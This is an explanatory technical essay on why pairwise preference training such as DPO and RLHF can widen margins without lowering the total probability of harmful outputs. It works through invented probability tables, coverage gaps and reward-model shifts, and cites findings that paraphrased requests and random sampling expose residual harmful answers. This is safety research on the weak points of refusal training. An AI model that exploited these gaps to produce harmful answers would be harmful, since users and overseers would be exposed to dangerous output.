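# Does preference training make harmful outputs rarer? Relative training signals and absolute probability

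## What is a comparative training signal, and what would it mean for harmful outputs to become rarer?

A large language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time, with some randomness. Developers first train it on an enormous body of documents, then train it further to answer questions usefully and decline dangerous requests. Much of this later training uses comparisons. A person, or another model acting as judge, marks one of two answers to the same prompt as better, and training shifts the model towards that answer relative to the other. A comparative training signal is any signal of this kind, which ranks answers against each other without grading them individually.

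In safety training, the better answer is usually a refusal, and the worse one gives harmful help. Training on these comparisons is meant to make the model produce harmful answers less often, but ranking two answers doesn't specify how often the model should produce either. How the ranking affects frequency depends on what a model's probabilities are, what the training formulas do to them, and which of several frequencies we mean.

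### The probability of a response

Language models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole response is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out:

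π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response of m tokens and π is the model. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 make a response with probability 0.18. Long responses have very low probabilities even when each token is likely. For example, a response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The formulas below therefore use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

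One token in the vocabulary is an end marker, so stopping is itself a step with a probability. At every step, the probabilities of the possible next tokens sum to one. Each complete response is one path through the tree of possible next tokens, so the probabilities of all complete responses to a prompt also sum to one, provided that no probability goes to paths that never end. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that fails this condition, a toy model over the letters a and b in which the end marker has probability zero once a b has appeared. Its finite strings have a total probability of only one third, and the rest goes to strings that never stop. The paper also proves that models built on the Transformer, the architecture behind most current systems, meet the condition.

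For a given prompt, then, a model has a fixed budget of probability. Whatever one response loses, other responses gain.

### From comparisons to a training objective

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic collected an early large set of such pairs for safety. Crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful answers, saw two responses at each turn and picked the more harmful one. The core dataset held 42,000 of these comparisons. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes the same kind of task and how its pairs were used to train a model that scores harmlessness. Workers on the first project could also indicate how strong their preference was, but Bai and colleagues dropped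 the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. A choice between a refusal and a dangerous recipe could therefore count as much as a choice between two insults. If both responses were harmful, the milder one still became the chosen response.

Developers use comparisons, despite the information they discard, partly because people find comparing easier. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, and *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) adds that comparisons can be reliable where absolute scores are fragile. Bai and colleagues contrast their data with that of LaMDA, a Google dialogue model whose developers used absolute ratings instead. Comparisons have a drawback even before training starts, because a single forced choice combines several criteria.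 *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), on clinical uses, warns that a clear and confident answer can win over a safer one.

To turn choices into something a computer can optimise, most methods adopt the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, the reward r, and that

P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

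with y⁺ for the chosen and y⁻ for the rejected response. In words: the chance that a judge prefers one response depends only on how far its score exceeds the other's. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%, whether the scores are 3 and 1 or −7 and −9. Rafailov and colleagues state the general fact: adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the predicted choices.

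In the standard pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a separate network, the reward model, to the pairs. For each pair they minimise

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

which is small when the reward model scores the chosen response well above the rejected one. They then let the language model generate responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to maximise

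average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) over the trained model's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, so the penalty keeps the trained model close to the reference model, and a larger β keeps it closer. The pipeline uses a lot of memory because the usual algorithm keeps four models loaded at once (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues' 2024 survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*).

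Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets rid of the separate reward model. The starting point is that the RLHF objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Each response's old probability gets multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and the divisor Z(x) brings the total back to one. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over all possible responses. But one can solve the equation for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x), and Z(x) is the same for both responses in a pair. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, so the awkward term cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

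−log σ( β log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ] )

Each of the two β log terms is the implicit reward of a response, which measures on a log scale how much more or less probable the response has become since the reference model. The margin is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The reference-relative margin is the margin under the trained model minus the margin under the reference model. DPO enlarges the reference-relative margin, and its loss depends on the two responses' probabilities only through that quantity.

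At the start of training the two models are identical, so the reference-relative margin is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. With β at 0.1, a margin of 20 reduces the loss to about 0.127. By then the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's has grown by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million.

DPO has many successors, but not all of them are distinct. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, tested 33 preference objectives for algebraic equivalence and found that ten, including DPO, reduce to a single form.

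### How refusal training uses pairs

In refusal training, the prompt is a request the model should decline, the chosen response is usually a refusal, and the rejected response complies. A model that refused everything would fit these pairs perfectly, so developers also add pairs in which the prompt is harmless, the chosen response is helpful, and the rejected response is a needless refusal. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an NVIDIA model, describes reward-model safety data in which both harmful compliance and over-refusal are used as rejected responses.

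In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of building preference pairs for a small chat model from the Chinese video company Bilibili. Both used the model's own answer as the rejected response. When the chosen responses were human-written refusals, the model refused too much and lost other abilities. Li and colleagues attributed this to the refusals being improbable text for that model. They then switched to refusals that the model itself wrote under a special instruction.

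Other teams grade answers but discard the grades before training. For LLM-jp-4, a family of Japanese models, a judge model scored candidate answers to safety prompts from 1 to 5, and the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes taking the highest scorer as chosen and the lowest as rejected. An answer that scores 3 is therefore chosen if the other candidates score lower and rejected if they score higher. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) apply an absolute standard. They sample answers on-policy, meaning from the model they are about to train, and sort them into safe and unsafe using a threshold on a harm score before pairing them. But they use the threshold only to prepare the data. The DPO loss receives the finished pair, with no record of how harmful the rejected answer was.

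On-policy sampling also leaves gaps. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports 58,272 pairs for the model Apertus, of which 5,088 concern harmful prompts. Most harmful prompts gave no pair because the model never complied with them, so there was no response to reject. The data therefore has no comparison that directly addresses whatever small chance of compliance remains on those prompts.

Refusal pairs are also lopsided. Zhang and colleagues gave 1,000 harmful requests to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model from Meta, and half of the responses began with "I cannot provide information". For ordinary requests, the most common five-word opening appeared in about 1% of responses. So such a model refuses with a few stock sentences, whereas the same dangerous answer can be worded in countless ways, and each pair includes only one of them.

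### Three quantities that can move separately

"Harmful outputs became rarer" can therefore refer to at least three different numbers.

The narrowest is the probability of one listed harmful response, π(y⁻ | x): the chance that the model, given this prompt, produces exactly the rejected text in the data, token for token. Harmful mass is much broader. It is the total probability, for one prompt, of all disallowed responses, whether the data lists them or not:

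H(x) = the sum of π(y | x) over every disallowed response y

And the harmful-output rate is the average of H(x) over a stated distribution of prompts, at stated sampling settings.

Researchers who measure rare failures have needed the same distinctions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) computed the probability of one fixed harmful sentence in most of their misuse experiments, because this takes only a single pass through the model. They acknowledge that this probability may not reflect how likely the model is to give useful instructions worded differently. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate harmful mass itself, which they call "query-risk", using a judge model to decide which responses are harmful.

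Their results also show why the definition of the rate must specify sampling settings and prompts. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they instead drew 10,000 random responses per request from the model's own probabilities, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The second figure isn't a harmful-output rate either, because a request counts even if only one of its 10,000 responses is harmful, but it shows that harmful mass was above zero for most of the requests that had looked safe. Harmful mass also depends on a request's wording. For one request to the same model, the estimate was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, and for the worst of 25 innocuous-looking paraphrases it was 0.28.

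A small invented example shows how the quantities can separate. Take one harmful prompt, with probabilities far larger than real responses have, before and after training on a single pair:

| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal in the data (chosen) | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| The harmful answer in the data (rejected) | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| All other harmful answers | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| All other harmless answers | 0.10 | 0.08 |
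| **Harmful mass** | **0.30** | **0.30** |

The measures that a developer watches during training improved. The refusal became more probable, and the listed harmful answer became ten times less probable. The margin rose from 1.79 to 4.13, and with β at 0.1 the DPO loss fell from 0.693 to 0.583. But the model gives harmful help on this prompt three times in ten, exactly as often as before, because the probability that the listed answer lost went to other harmful answers.

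If we add a second prompt, whose harmful mass falls from 0.10 to 0.02, the change in the overall harmful-output rate depends on how often users send each prompt. The same change in the model lowers the rate from 0.20 to 0.16 if they send the two equally often, but only from 0.280 to 0.272 if nine requests in ten are the first prompt.

Real training need not behave like the table, but the worry has some basis. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes a DPO run with near-perfect training metrics after which the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests. A comparison acts on the relation between two listed responses. Does it control the probability of the listed harmful response, the total probability of harmful responses to that prompt, or the rate of harmful outputs across the prompts people send?

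## Does a wider margin guarantee that disallowed completions are rarer?

It doesn't. A loss such as DPO's depends on two log-probabilities only through their difference, and the difference stays the same if both move together. For any constant c,

( log π(y⁺ | x) + c ) − ( log π(y⁻ | x) + c ) = log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x)

Adding c to both log-probabilities multiplies both probabilities by eᶜ and leaves the margin unchanged. So a model that gives a refusal 60% probability and a listed harmful answer 1% has the same margin, and the same loss, as a model that gives them 6% and 0.1%. The second model assigns the remaining 94% to other responses, and the loss does not constrain which ones.

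This invented example has one prompt and four classes of response. Training on a single pair could produce the results in either of the last two columns.

| Response | Reference model | Good ending | Bad ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed refusal (chosen) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Listed harmful answer (rejected) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Other harmful answers | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Other harmless answers | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.439 |
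| **Harmful mass** | **0.20** | **0.03** | **0.501** |
| Margin | 1.10 | 4.09 | 4.09 |
| DPO loss (β = 1) | 0.693 | 0.049 | 0.049 |

In the bad ending, the listed harmful answer is a hundred times rarer than at the start, but the model gives harmful help half the time, up from one time in five. A developer who looks only at the loss and the margin can't tell the two endings apart.

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this problem likelihood underdetermination. They also point out that the loss does not correct it later. Each DPO update is weighted by σ(−βΔ), where Δ is the reference-relative margin. This weight shrinks towards zero as Δ grows, whatever the absolute probabilities are. In the bad ending, it has dropped from 0.5 to 0.048, so training has nearly stopped updating the model on this pair, even though the refusal is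 five times less probable than at the start.

### What a margin does bound

A margin isn't worthless. If the margin is m, then π(y⁻ | x) = π(y⁺ | x) × e⁻ᵐ, and since no probability exceeds one,

π(y⁻ | x) ≤ e⁻ᵐ

A margin of 4.09 therefore caps the probability of the listed harmful answer at about 1.7%. That cap could be useful for a one-word answer, but it is almost useless for a long one, because long responses are improbable anyway. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ before any safety training. Even a margin of 20 only caps it at 2 × 10⁻⁹, which is about 51 orders of magnitude higher.

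Length alone can also produce a huge margin. A stock refusal with probability 0.5 has a margin of about 138 over a long harmful answer with probability 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. The model could still be dangerous, since 10⁵⁹ different harmful answers of that probability would add up to 6%. That is a tiny fraction of the 10¹⁰⁰⁰ different 200-token strings that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows.

DPO controls the reference-relative margin, so the natural thing to ask is when a rise in Δ forces the rejected response below its reference probability. Rearranging the definition of Δ gives

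log[ π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ] = log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − Δ ≤ log[ 1 / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − Δ

The inequality again uses only the fact that π(y⁺ | x) can't exceed one. The right-hand side turns negative once

Δ > log[ 1 / π₀(y⁺ | x) ]

Past that point, the rejected response must have become rarer. Before it, the rejected response can become more common while the loss falls, as long as the chosen response's probability grows by a larger factor. If the refusal in the example rose from 0.30 to 0.80 and the listed harmful answer from 0.10 to 0.15, the loss at β = 1 would fall from 0.693 to 0.446.

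The threshold is lower when the chosen response was more probable to begin with, which makes refusals a favourable case. For a refusal with reference probability 0.30, Δ has to exceed only 1.20. With β at 0.1, any loss below 0.635 on that pair guarantees that it does. For a 200-token chosen response with a probability of 0.9 per token, Δ has to exceed 21, which requires a loss below 0.115. At 0.5 per token, Δ has to exceed 139, and the loss has to fall to about one millionth. The improbable human-written refusals that Bilibili's team tried would have had thresholds towards the high end of this range.

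All of this concerns one listed answer. The total probability of harmful outputs has a simpler limit, which is one minus the absolute probability of the refusal, because the probabilities of all outputs sum to one. That limit is 0.40 in the good ending and 0.94 in the bad one, even though the margin is the same in both.

### What a perfect loss still permits

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) shows that further training need not fix the bad outcome. It studies an idealised case with no separate prompts, only pairs of responses. No response appears in more than one pair, and the model has a separate parameter for each response, so it can raise or lower any of them independently.

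If the reference model also gives every response some probability, their Corollary 1 shows that driving the DPO loss to its minimum requires only that the total probability of the listed rejected responses go to zero and that each listed chosen response keep some probability above zero. Nearly all the probability may therefore go to responses that never appeared in the data, leaving almost none for the chosen ones. In refusal training, this guarantees that the harmful answers listed as rejected become rare, but not that other harmful answers do.

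When a dataset holds one judgement per pair, the chosen response has won every comparison. Under the Bradley-Terry model, only an infinite difference in reward makes a win certain, so the loss keeps improving as the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's grows without limit. Fisch and colleagues show that β, which is supposed to keep the model near the reference, can slow the approach to this degenerate solution but can't make training converge to a different one.

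Fisch and colleagues argue that their assumptions are closer to practice than they look, since models have billions of parameters and datasets rarely hold more than a few judgements per pair. That seems right for the listed responses. But assuming separate parameters for each response also rules out the generalisation developers are counting on, where a model trained to refuse one dangerous recipe also stops producing similar recipes that nobody listed. Real networks share parameters across responses, so training on one response can have this effect on others, but it can also have unwanted effects. The corollary establishes that the loss permits the bad outcome, but not how often training leads to it.

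A wider margin doesn't guarantee that disallowed completions are rarer, even when the comparisons are sampled from the model itself. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give a counterexample with three responses, a, b and c. Judges prefer a to b, and they prefer both by far to c. The reference model produces only a and b, with a the more likely, and all the training pairs come from its outputs, so no pair contains c. A model that favors a over b more strongly than the reference model does, but mostly produces c, has a lower DPO loss and much worse outputs. In an example with invented numbers, the probabilities of a, b and c go from 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to 0.09, 0.01 and 0.90. The ratio of a to b grows sixfold, and if a wins every comparison, the loss at β = 1 falls from 0.693 to 0.154.

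The zero is unrealistic, because a language model gives nearly every string some probability. Replacing it with one in a billion changes little, since a sample of ordinary size would still contain no c. The Apertus data had this kind of gap for most of its harmful prompts.

The RLHF objective would heavily penalize the move to c, because its KL term averages over the responses that the trained model produces. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that when the comparisons don't cover the possible responses, some of the models that DPO's loss allows score minus infinity on the RLHF objective. It proves that IPO, a variant of DPO designed to be less prone to extreme solutions, also needs full coverage for a guarantee.

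### When comparisons do fix every probability

It would be a mistake to conclude that relative information can never determine absolute probabilities. With enough of it, it does. Suppose that instead of single votes we know the true share α of judges who prefer response y to response y′, and that these shares follow the Bradley-Terry model. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, prove that perfect optimisation of either DPO or RLHF then leads to the same ratio:

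π*(y | x) / π*(y′ | x) = π₀(y | x) / π₀(y′ | x) × ( α / (1 − α) )^(1/β)

Each comparison fixes the ratio between two responses' probabilities. If we know the ratio of a to b and of b to c, we also know the ratio of a to c. Comparisons that link all possible responses into one connected network therefore determine every ratio, which can be done with one fewer comparison than there are responses. Because the probabilities must sum to one, the ratios also determine their absolute values. Shift invariance doesn't matter here, because adding the same constant to every log-probability would change that sum.

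The four-class example illustrates this if each class is a single response and β is 1. Suppose judges prefer the refusal to each harmful answer 90% of the time and split evenly between the refusal and the other harmless answer. The 9 to 1 odds divide each harmful answer's weight by nine relative to the refusal, so the four weights become 0.30, 0.011, 0.011 and 0.50. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.365, 0.014, 0.014 and 0.608. This is the only solution, and it lowers the total probability of harmful answers from 0.20 to 0.027.

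If we delete the one comparison that involves the other harmful answer, the remaining three responses keep their ratios to each other, but that answer can take any share of the probability. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that any minimiser of the DPO loss remains a minimiser if we multiply the probabilities of all responses in the data by a common factor and spread the rest of the probability over the other responses in any way. Fisch and colleagues study a method that matches differences in a known reward instead of learning from votes. They prove that if the pairs reach every possible response, minimising their loss recovers the RLHF optimum exactly.

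Comparisons could provide enough signal in principle, but there are far too many responses to compare, so the data's coverage is incomplete. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that if the data contain no high-reward responses, DPO can't be relied on to promote them, however low the loss gets. By the same reasoning, DPO can't be relied on to suppress bad responses that the data omit. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) expresses doubt that any fixed dataset could cover enough for the strongest models.

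Real neural networks generalise, so coverage is a matter of degree. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proposes measuring it by "connectivity degree", which is how tightly the comparisons in a dataset constrain the scores of the relevant responses. For a plain ranking of separate items, this reduces to a standard measure of how well connected a graph is, which is zero when the graph is disconnected. The upper bound on the error in the learned scores grows as connectivity shrinks.

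They computed it for reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each trained on 10,000 pairs from one dataset and tested on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. Two datasets with many safety comparisons were poorly connected to that test set. Anthropic's HH-RLHF scored 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ and PKU-SafeRLHF 0.85 × 10⁻⁴, against 9.0 × 10⁻⁴ for UltraFeedback's own training pairs. Reward models trained on the two safety datasets ordered 74% to 75% of the test pairs correctly, against 82% for the one trained on UltraFeedback. This is evidence that safety comparisons constrain scores only weakly on other kinds of prompts. Measuring how well they cover harmful answers would require a test set of harmful answers.

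Changing how the loss is computed may also achieve the effect of coverage without more votes. Guo and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, the DPO loss splits into two parts. One part uses the votes and acts directly on the log-probability of each response. The other ignores the votes and holds the model near the reference by comparing how much the probabilities of different responses have changed. Standard DPO computes this second part only on the labelled pairs, which brings back the underdetermination. If it is computed over all possible responses, then at any optimum the probability of every response absent from the data changes by the same factor C relative to the reference model, while the probabilities of favoured responses change by more than C and those of disfavoured responses by less.

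Suppose that in refusal training every favoured response is harmless and every disfavoured one is harmful. Then no harmful response grows by more than a factor of C and no harmless response grows by less, so the ratio of harmful to harmless probability falls, and the total probability of harmful responses must fall too. This rules out the bad ending, which multiplied the probability of the other harmful answers by five and that of the other harmless ones by 0.88.

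The result holds only if an optimum exists, the model is flexible enough to reach it, and the preferred answer in every pair is harmless. The last condition fails when both answers in a pair are harmful and the milder one wins, as happened in Anthropic's early data. Nobody can compute the full term over 10¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, so Guo and colleagues train with an approximation.

Full coverage also determines only the endpoint of training, and developers stop before reaching it. Zhang and Ranganath give a second example in which the comparisons cover all three responses, come from the current model, and record exactly how often judges prefer each response. Judges prefer a to b 90% of the time and b to c 60% of the time, and the starting probabilities of a, b and c are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. A model with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 has a loss of 0.51. A second model, with probabilities 0.8, 0.001 and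 0.199, has a higher loss of 0.78, but judges prefer its outputs to the original model's 67% of the time, compared with 54% for the first model. If c were the disallowed response, the model with the higher loss would produce it less often.

### A growing margin that still favours the harmful answer

So far the trained model has at least ranked the refusal above the listed harmful answer. Even that isn't guaranteed, because DPO rewards improvement over the reference model, and the reference model may start far behind. Suppose it gives the refusal 0.01 and the harmful answer 0.60, and training moves them to 0.10 and 0.30. The ratio has improved twentyfold, so the loss at β = 1 is again 0.049. The harmful answer is still three times as probable as the refusal. (It is also half as probable as it was, so a negative margin doesn't mean that training failed to reduce harm.)

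In 2024, Chen and colleagues measured how common such rankings were. They defined ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response at least as much probability as the rejected one. Most of the preference-trained models they tested, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, scored below 60% on common datasets. On one validation set, four models scored between 40% and 42%, whereas perfect training would typically have brought them above 90%. DPO rarely corrected a pair that the reference model had ranked wrongly.

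These percentages come from old models and are out of date. They also don't transfer directly to refusals. In general preference data the chosen response is usually longer, which lowers its probability, but in refusal pairs it is often much shorter. A refusal may therefore be more probable than a long harmful answer before training starts because of its length rather than its safety.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, build a larger claim on the same observation. They define an "undesirable solution space": the models that have improved on the reference margin but still favour the rejected response. They then argue that DPO and RLHF pursue the same objective only if, for every pair,

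reference margin > −( reward difference ) / β

Under this condition, the RLHF optimum itself favours the chosen response. When the condition does not hold, according to the paper, RLHF optimises for absolute alignment with human preferences, while DPO optimises only for an advantage over the reference model.

The claim doesn't survive a direct check. Take a reference margin of −5, a reward difference of 1 and β at 0.5. The condition fails, since −5 is below −2. The RLHF optimum has a margin of −5 + 1/0.5 = −3. For DPO, a reward difference of 1 means that 73.1% of judges prefer the chosen response and 26.9% prefer the other. With both groups of votes in the data, the expected loss on the pair is

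−0.731 × log σ(βΔ) − 0.269 × log σ(−βΔ)

which is smallest where σ(βΔ) = 0.731. That gives βΔ = 1, so Δ = 2 and the margin is −3, exactly as in RLHF. Chen and colleagues' formula says the same for any reference model, and so does a proposition in Kim and colleagues. Yang and colleagues' own appendix uses the same expression for both optima.

Their proof reaches the opposite conclusion because it changes the data partway. They use the full vote shares to show that the methods agree when the condition holds. To show that the methods otherwise diverge, they shift a little more probability to the chosen response and observe that the DPO loss falls, but here they count only the votes for that response. With one-sided votes, the loss falls for every reference margin, +5 as well as −5, and the step never uses the failed condition. DPO departs from the RLHF optimum here because of the one-sided data,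 which Fisch and colleagues analysed, and the reference model's ranking plays no part. The two losses do differ away from the optimum, as Zhang and Ranganath's examples show, but they do so whatever the reference model prefers.

If the reference model strongly favours a harmful answer, the optimum of both methods may favour it too, even when the loss is low. For example, with β at 0.1 and a reference margin of −46.7, the loss on a pair is below 0.01 when the model gives the two responses equal probability. Margins of that size are ordinary, since Yang and colleagues found that reference margins had a standard deviation of 46.7 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a general preference dataset.

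They also report that their condition failed for 45.5% of the pairs. I think this figure mainly reflects how many pairs the model initially ranked in the wrong order, because the correction from the reward averaged only 0.20.

 In three deliberately corrupted reference models, the two shares differed by at most 0.3 percentage points.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which adds a term to the RLHF objective that rewards a positive margin. The resulting loss subtracts an offset from the reference-relative margin:

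−log σ( βΔ − γ [ 1/π₀(y⁺ | x) + 1/π₀(y⁻ | x) ] )

The margin must now exceed the offset before the loss becomes small, and a large enough γ makes the optimal margin positive for every pair in the dataset. With γ at 0.25, the value used in the experiments, the formula taken literally gives an offset of more than 300 million for a response with probability 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a working version presumably uses some length-adjusted probability. A stricter variant sets a minimum margin for each pair.

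CPO outperformed DPO in the experiments, especially when the starting model was bad. To produce the bad starting model, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20% of the data. They then trained it on the rest with either DPO or CPO. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers to everyday requests, the length-adjusted win rate was 27.6% for CPO and 17.2% for DPO. With the ordinary starting model, the rates were 26.6% for CPO and 25.1% for DPO. The benchmarks measure conversational quality, and none of the experiments tested for harmful outputs.

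Like the DPO loss, the CPO loss does not measure harmful mass. Its offset depends only on the reference model, so adding a constant to the log-probabilities of both responses leaves the loss unchanged. A positive margin also guarantees less than the term "absolute alignment" suggests. The bad ending in the four-class example has a margin of 4.09 and a harmful mass of 0.501. Yang and colleagues need a connected network of comparisons to get from pairwise margins to the whole distribution. They expect ordinary datasets to provide one, but a network built from the responses in a dataset gives no information about the harmful answers outside it.

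## Do full rankings, reward models or reinforcement learning supply the missing constraint?

Comparing pairs of answers does not determine the total probability that a model gives to harmful ones. Rankings of many answers and reward models that can score any answer leave the same gap. Reinforcement learning (RL) on the model's own output closes part of it, because harmful answers that the model produces often will appear in its samples, where a grader can penalise them.

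### Rankings of many answers

Annotators can often put several responses in order at once. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, recall that the developers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, collected such rankings but then split them into all possible pairs. A ranking of nine responses makes 36 pairs. Tang and Feng train on the whole ranking instead. The usual statistical model for this, Plackett-Luce, treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best of all the responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For three responses with scores r,

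P(a, then b, then c) = e^r(a) / ( e^r(a) + e^r(b) + e^r(c) ) × e^r(b) / ( e^r(b) + e^r(c) )

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give this order a probability of 0.49, and so do scores of −8, −9 and −10, because adding a constant to every score multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by the same number. Tang and Feng derive six losses, for pairs, single best choices and partial rankings under two statistical models. All six depend only on differences between the responses' implicit rewards.

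A longer ranking improves coverage, since it can constrain nine responses where a pair constrains two. But it has no zero point separating acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. One list might contain a refusal, a safe overview, a partial recipe for a poison and a full recipe. Another might contain four full recipes, from the vaguest to the most precise. The loss is computed the same way for both lists, so in the second it favours the vaguest recipe over the other three, and nothing in the data marks all four as unacceptable.

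Annotators could mark a cutoff in each ranking and disallow everything below it, but that cutoff would be an absolute label, and these losses have no term for it. A weaker remedy is to include the same stock refusal in every list. Zeng and colleagues note that comparisons can determine a unique reward once the reward of one reference response is known, and the refusal could be that reference. We would then know which answers judges consider worse than refusing, but not which are disallowed, because a rude or useless answer to a harmless question may also rank below a refusal.

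### The free constant in a reward model

A reward model fitted to comparisons can have all its scores for a prompt x shifted by a constant c(x), which can differ for each prompt. For one dangerous request the model might score a refusal at 3 and a recipe at 1, and for another it might score them at −4 and −6. A developer who blocked every answer with a score below zero would let the first recipe through and block the second refusal. Real networks share parameters across prompts, which probably ties the constants together to some extent, but the training loss doesn't require this.

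Adding a constant c(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt x doesn't change which policy is best under RL, because it raises the average reward on that prompt by c(x) whatever the model does. Shifting the zero point of a pointwise grader, which judges each answer on its own, doesn't change the best policy either. But such a grader does provide a known gap between harmful and allowed answers. For example, if it gives every disallowed answer 0 and every allowed answer 1, harmful answers score 1 point lower on every prompt.

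In a model fitted to comparisons, the gap between two answers' scores depends on how the judges vote. If 95% of judges prefer a harmless answer to a harmful one, the Bradley-Terry gap is log 19, or about 2.94. If only 60% prefer the harmless answer, perhaps because the harmful one is better written, the gap is 0.41, and the scores of two harmful answers can easily differ by more.

Developers use both kinds of model. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a safety reward model trained on pairs that experts annotated for violations. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes using 66,000 preference pairs for helpfulness and, for safety, responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

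### What a score gap does to harmful mass

The exact RLHF solution given earlier, π₀ × exp(r/β) / Z, is what *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes as an exponential tilt of the original model. To see what the tilt does to harmful mass, suppose that every harmless answer to a prompt scores s and every harmful answer scores s − D. If harmful mass was H₀ under the reference model, then at the optimum

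H = H₀ × exp( (s − D)/β ) / Z and 1 − H = (1 − H₀) × exp( s/β ) / Z

Dividing the first equation by the second removes both Z and s:

H / (1 − H) = H₀ / (1 − H₀) × exp( −D/β )

The odds of a harmful answer shrink by a fixed factor. The result therefore depends heavily on where the prompt started:

| Harmful mass before | D/β = 1 | D/β = 3 | D/β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.37% | 0.05% | 0.002% |
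| 20% | 8.4% | 1.2% | 0.06% |
| 90% | 77% | 31% | 2.2% |
| 99% | 97% | 83% | 20% |

When D/β is 3, a prompt that produced harmful answers 20% of the time before training produces them about 1.2% of the time afterwards. A prompt that started at 90%, such as one with a successful jailbreak, still produces them about 31% of the time, even with perfect optimisation and a reward model that ranks every answer correctly. Reducing that rate to 1% would require a D/β of 6.8.

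Real scores vary from answer to answer, so the factor becomes the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's harmful answers, divided by the same average over its harmless ones. Averages of exponentials depend mostly on their largest terms, so the harmful answers that the reward model scores like harmless ones contribute most to the harmful average. If 1% of the harmful probability mass scores as well as the harmless answers, the odds of harm can't fall below 1% of their starting value, however large D/β is. The prompt that started with a 90% probability of harm would stay above 8%.

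*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds a similar balance in a model of RL with an unreliable grader. Without a KL penalty, the total probability of wrong answers goes to zero if the grader does better than chance and to one if it does worse. With a KL penalty of any positive weight β, the probability settles between zero and one, at the point where β times the shift in log-odds equals the push from the reward.

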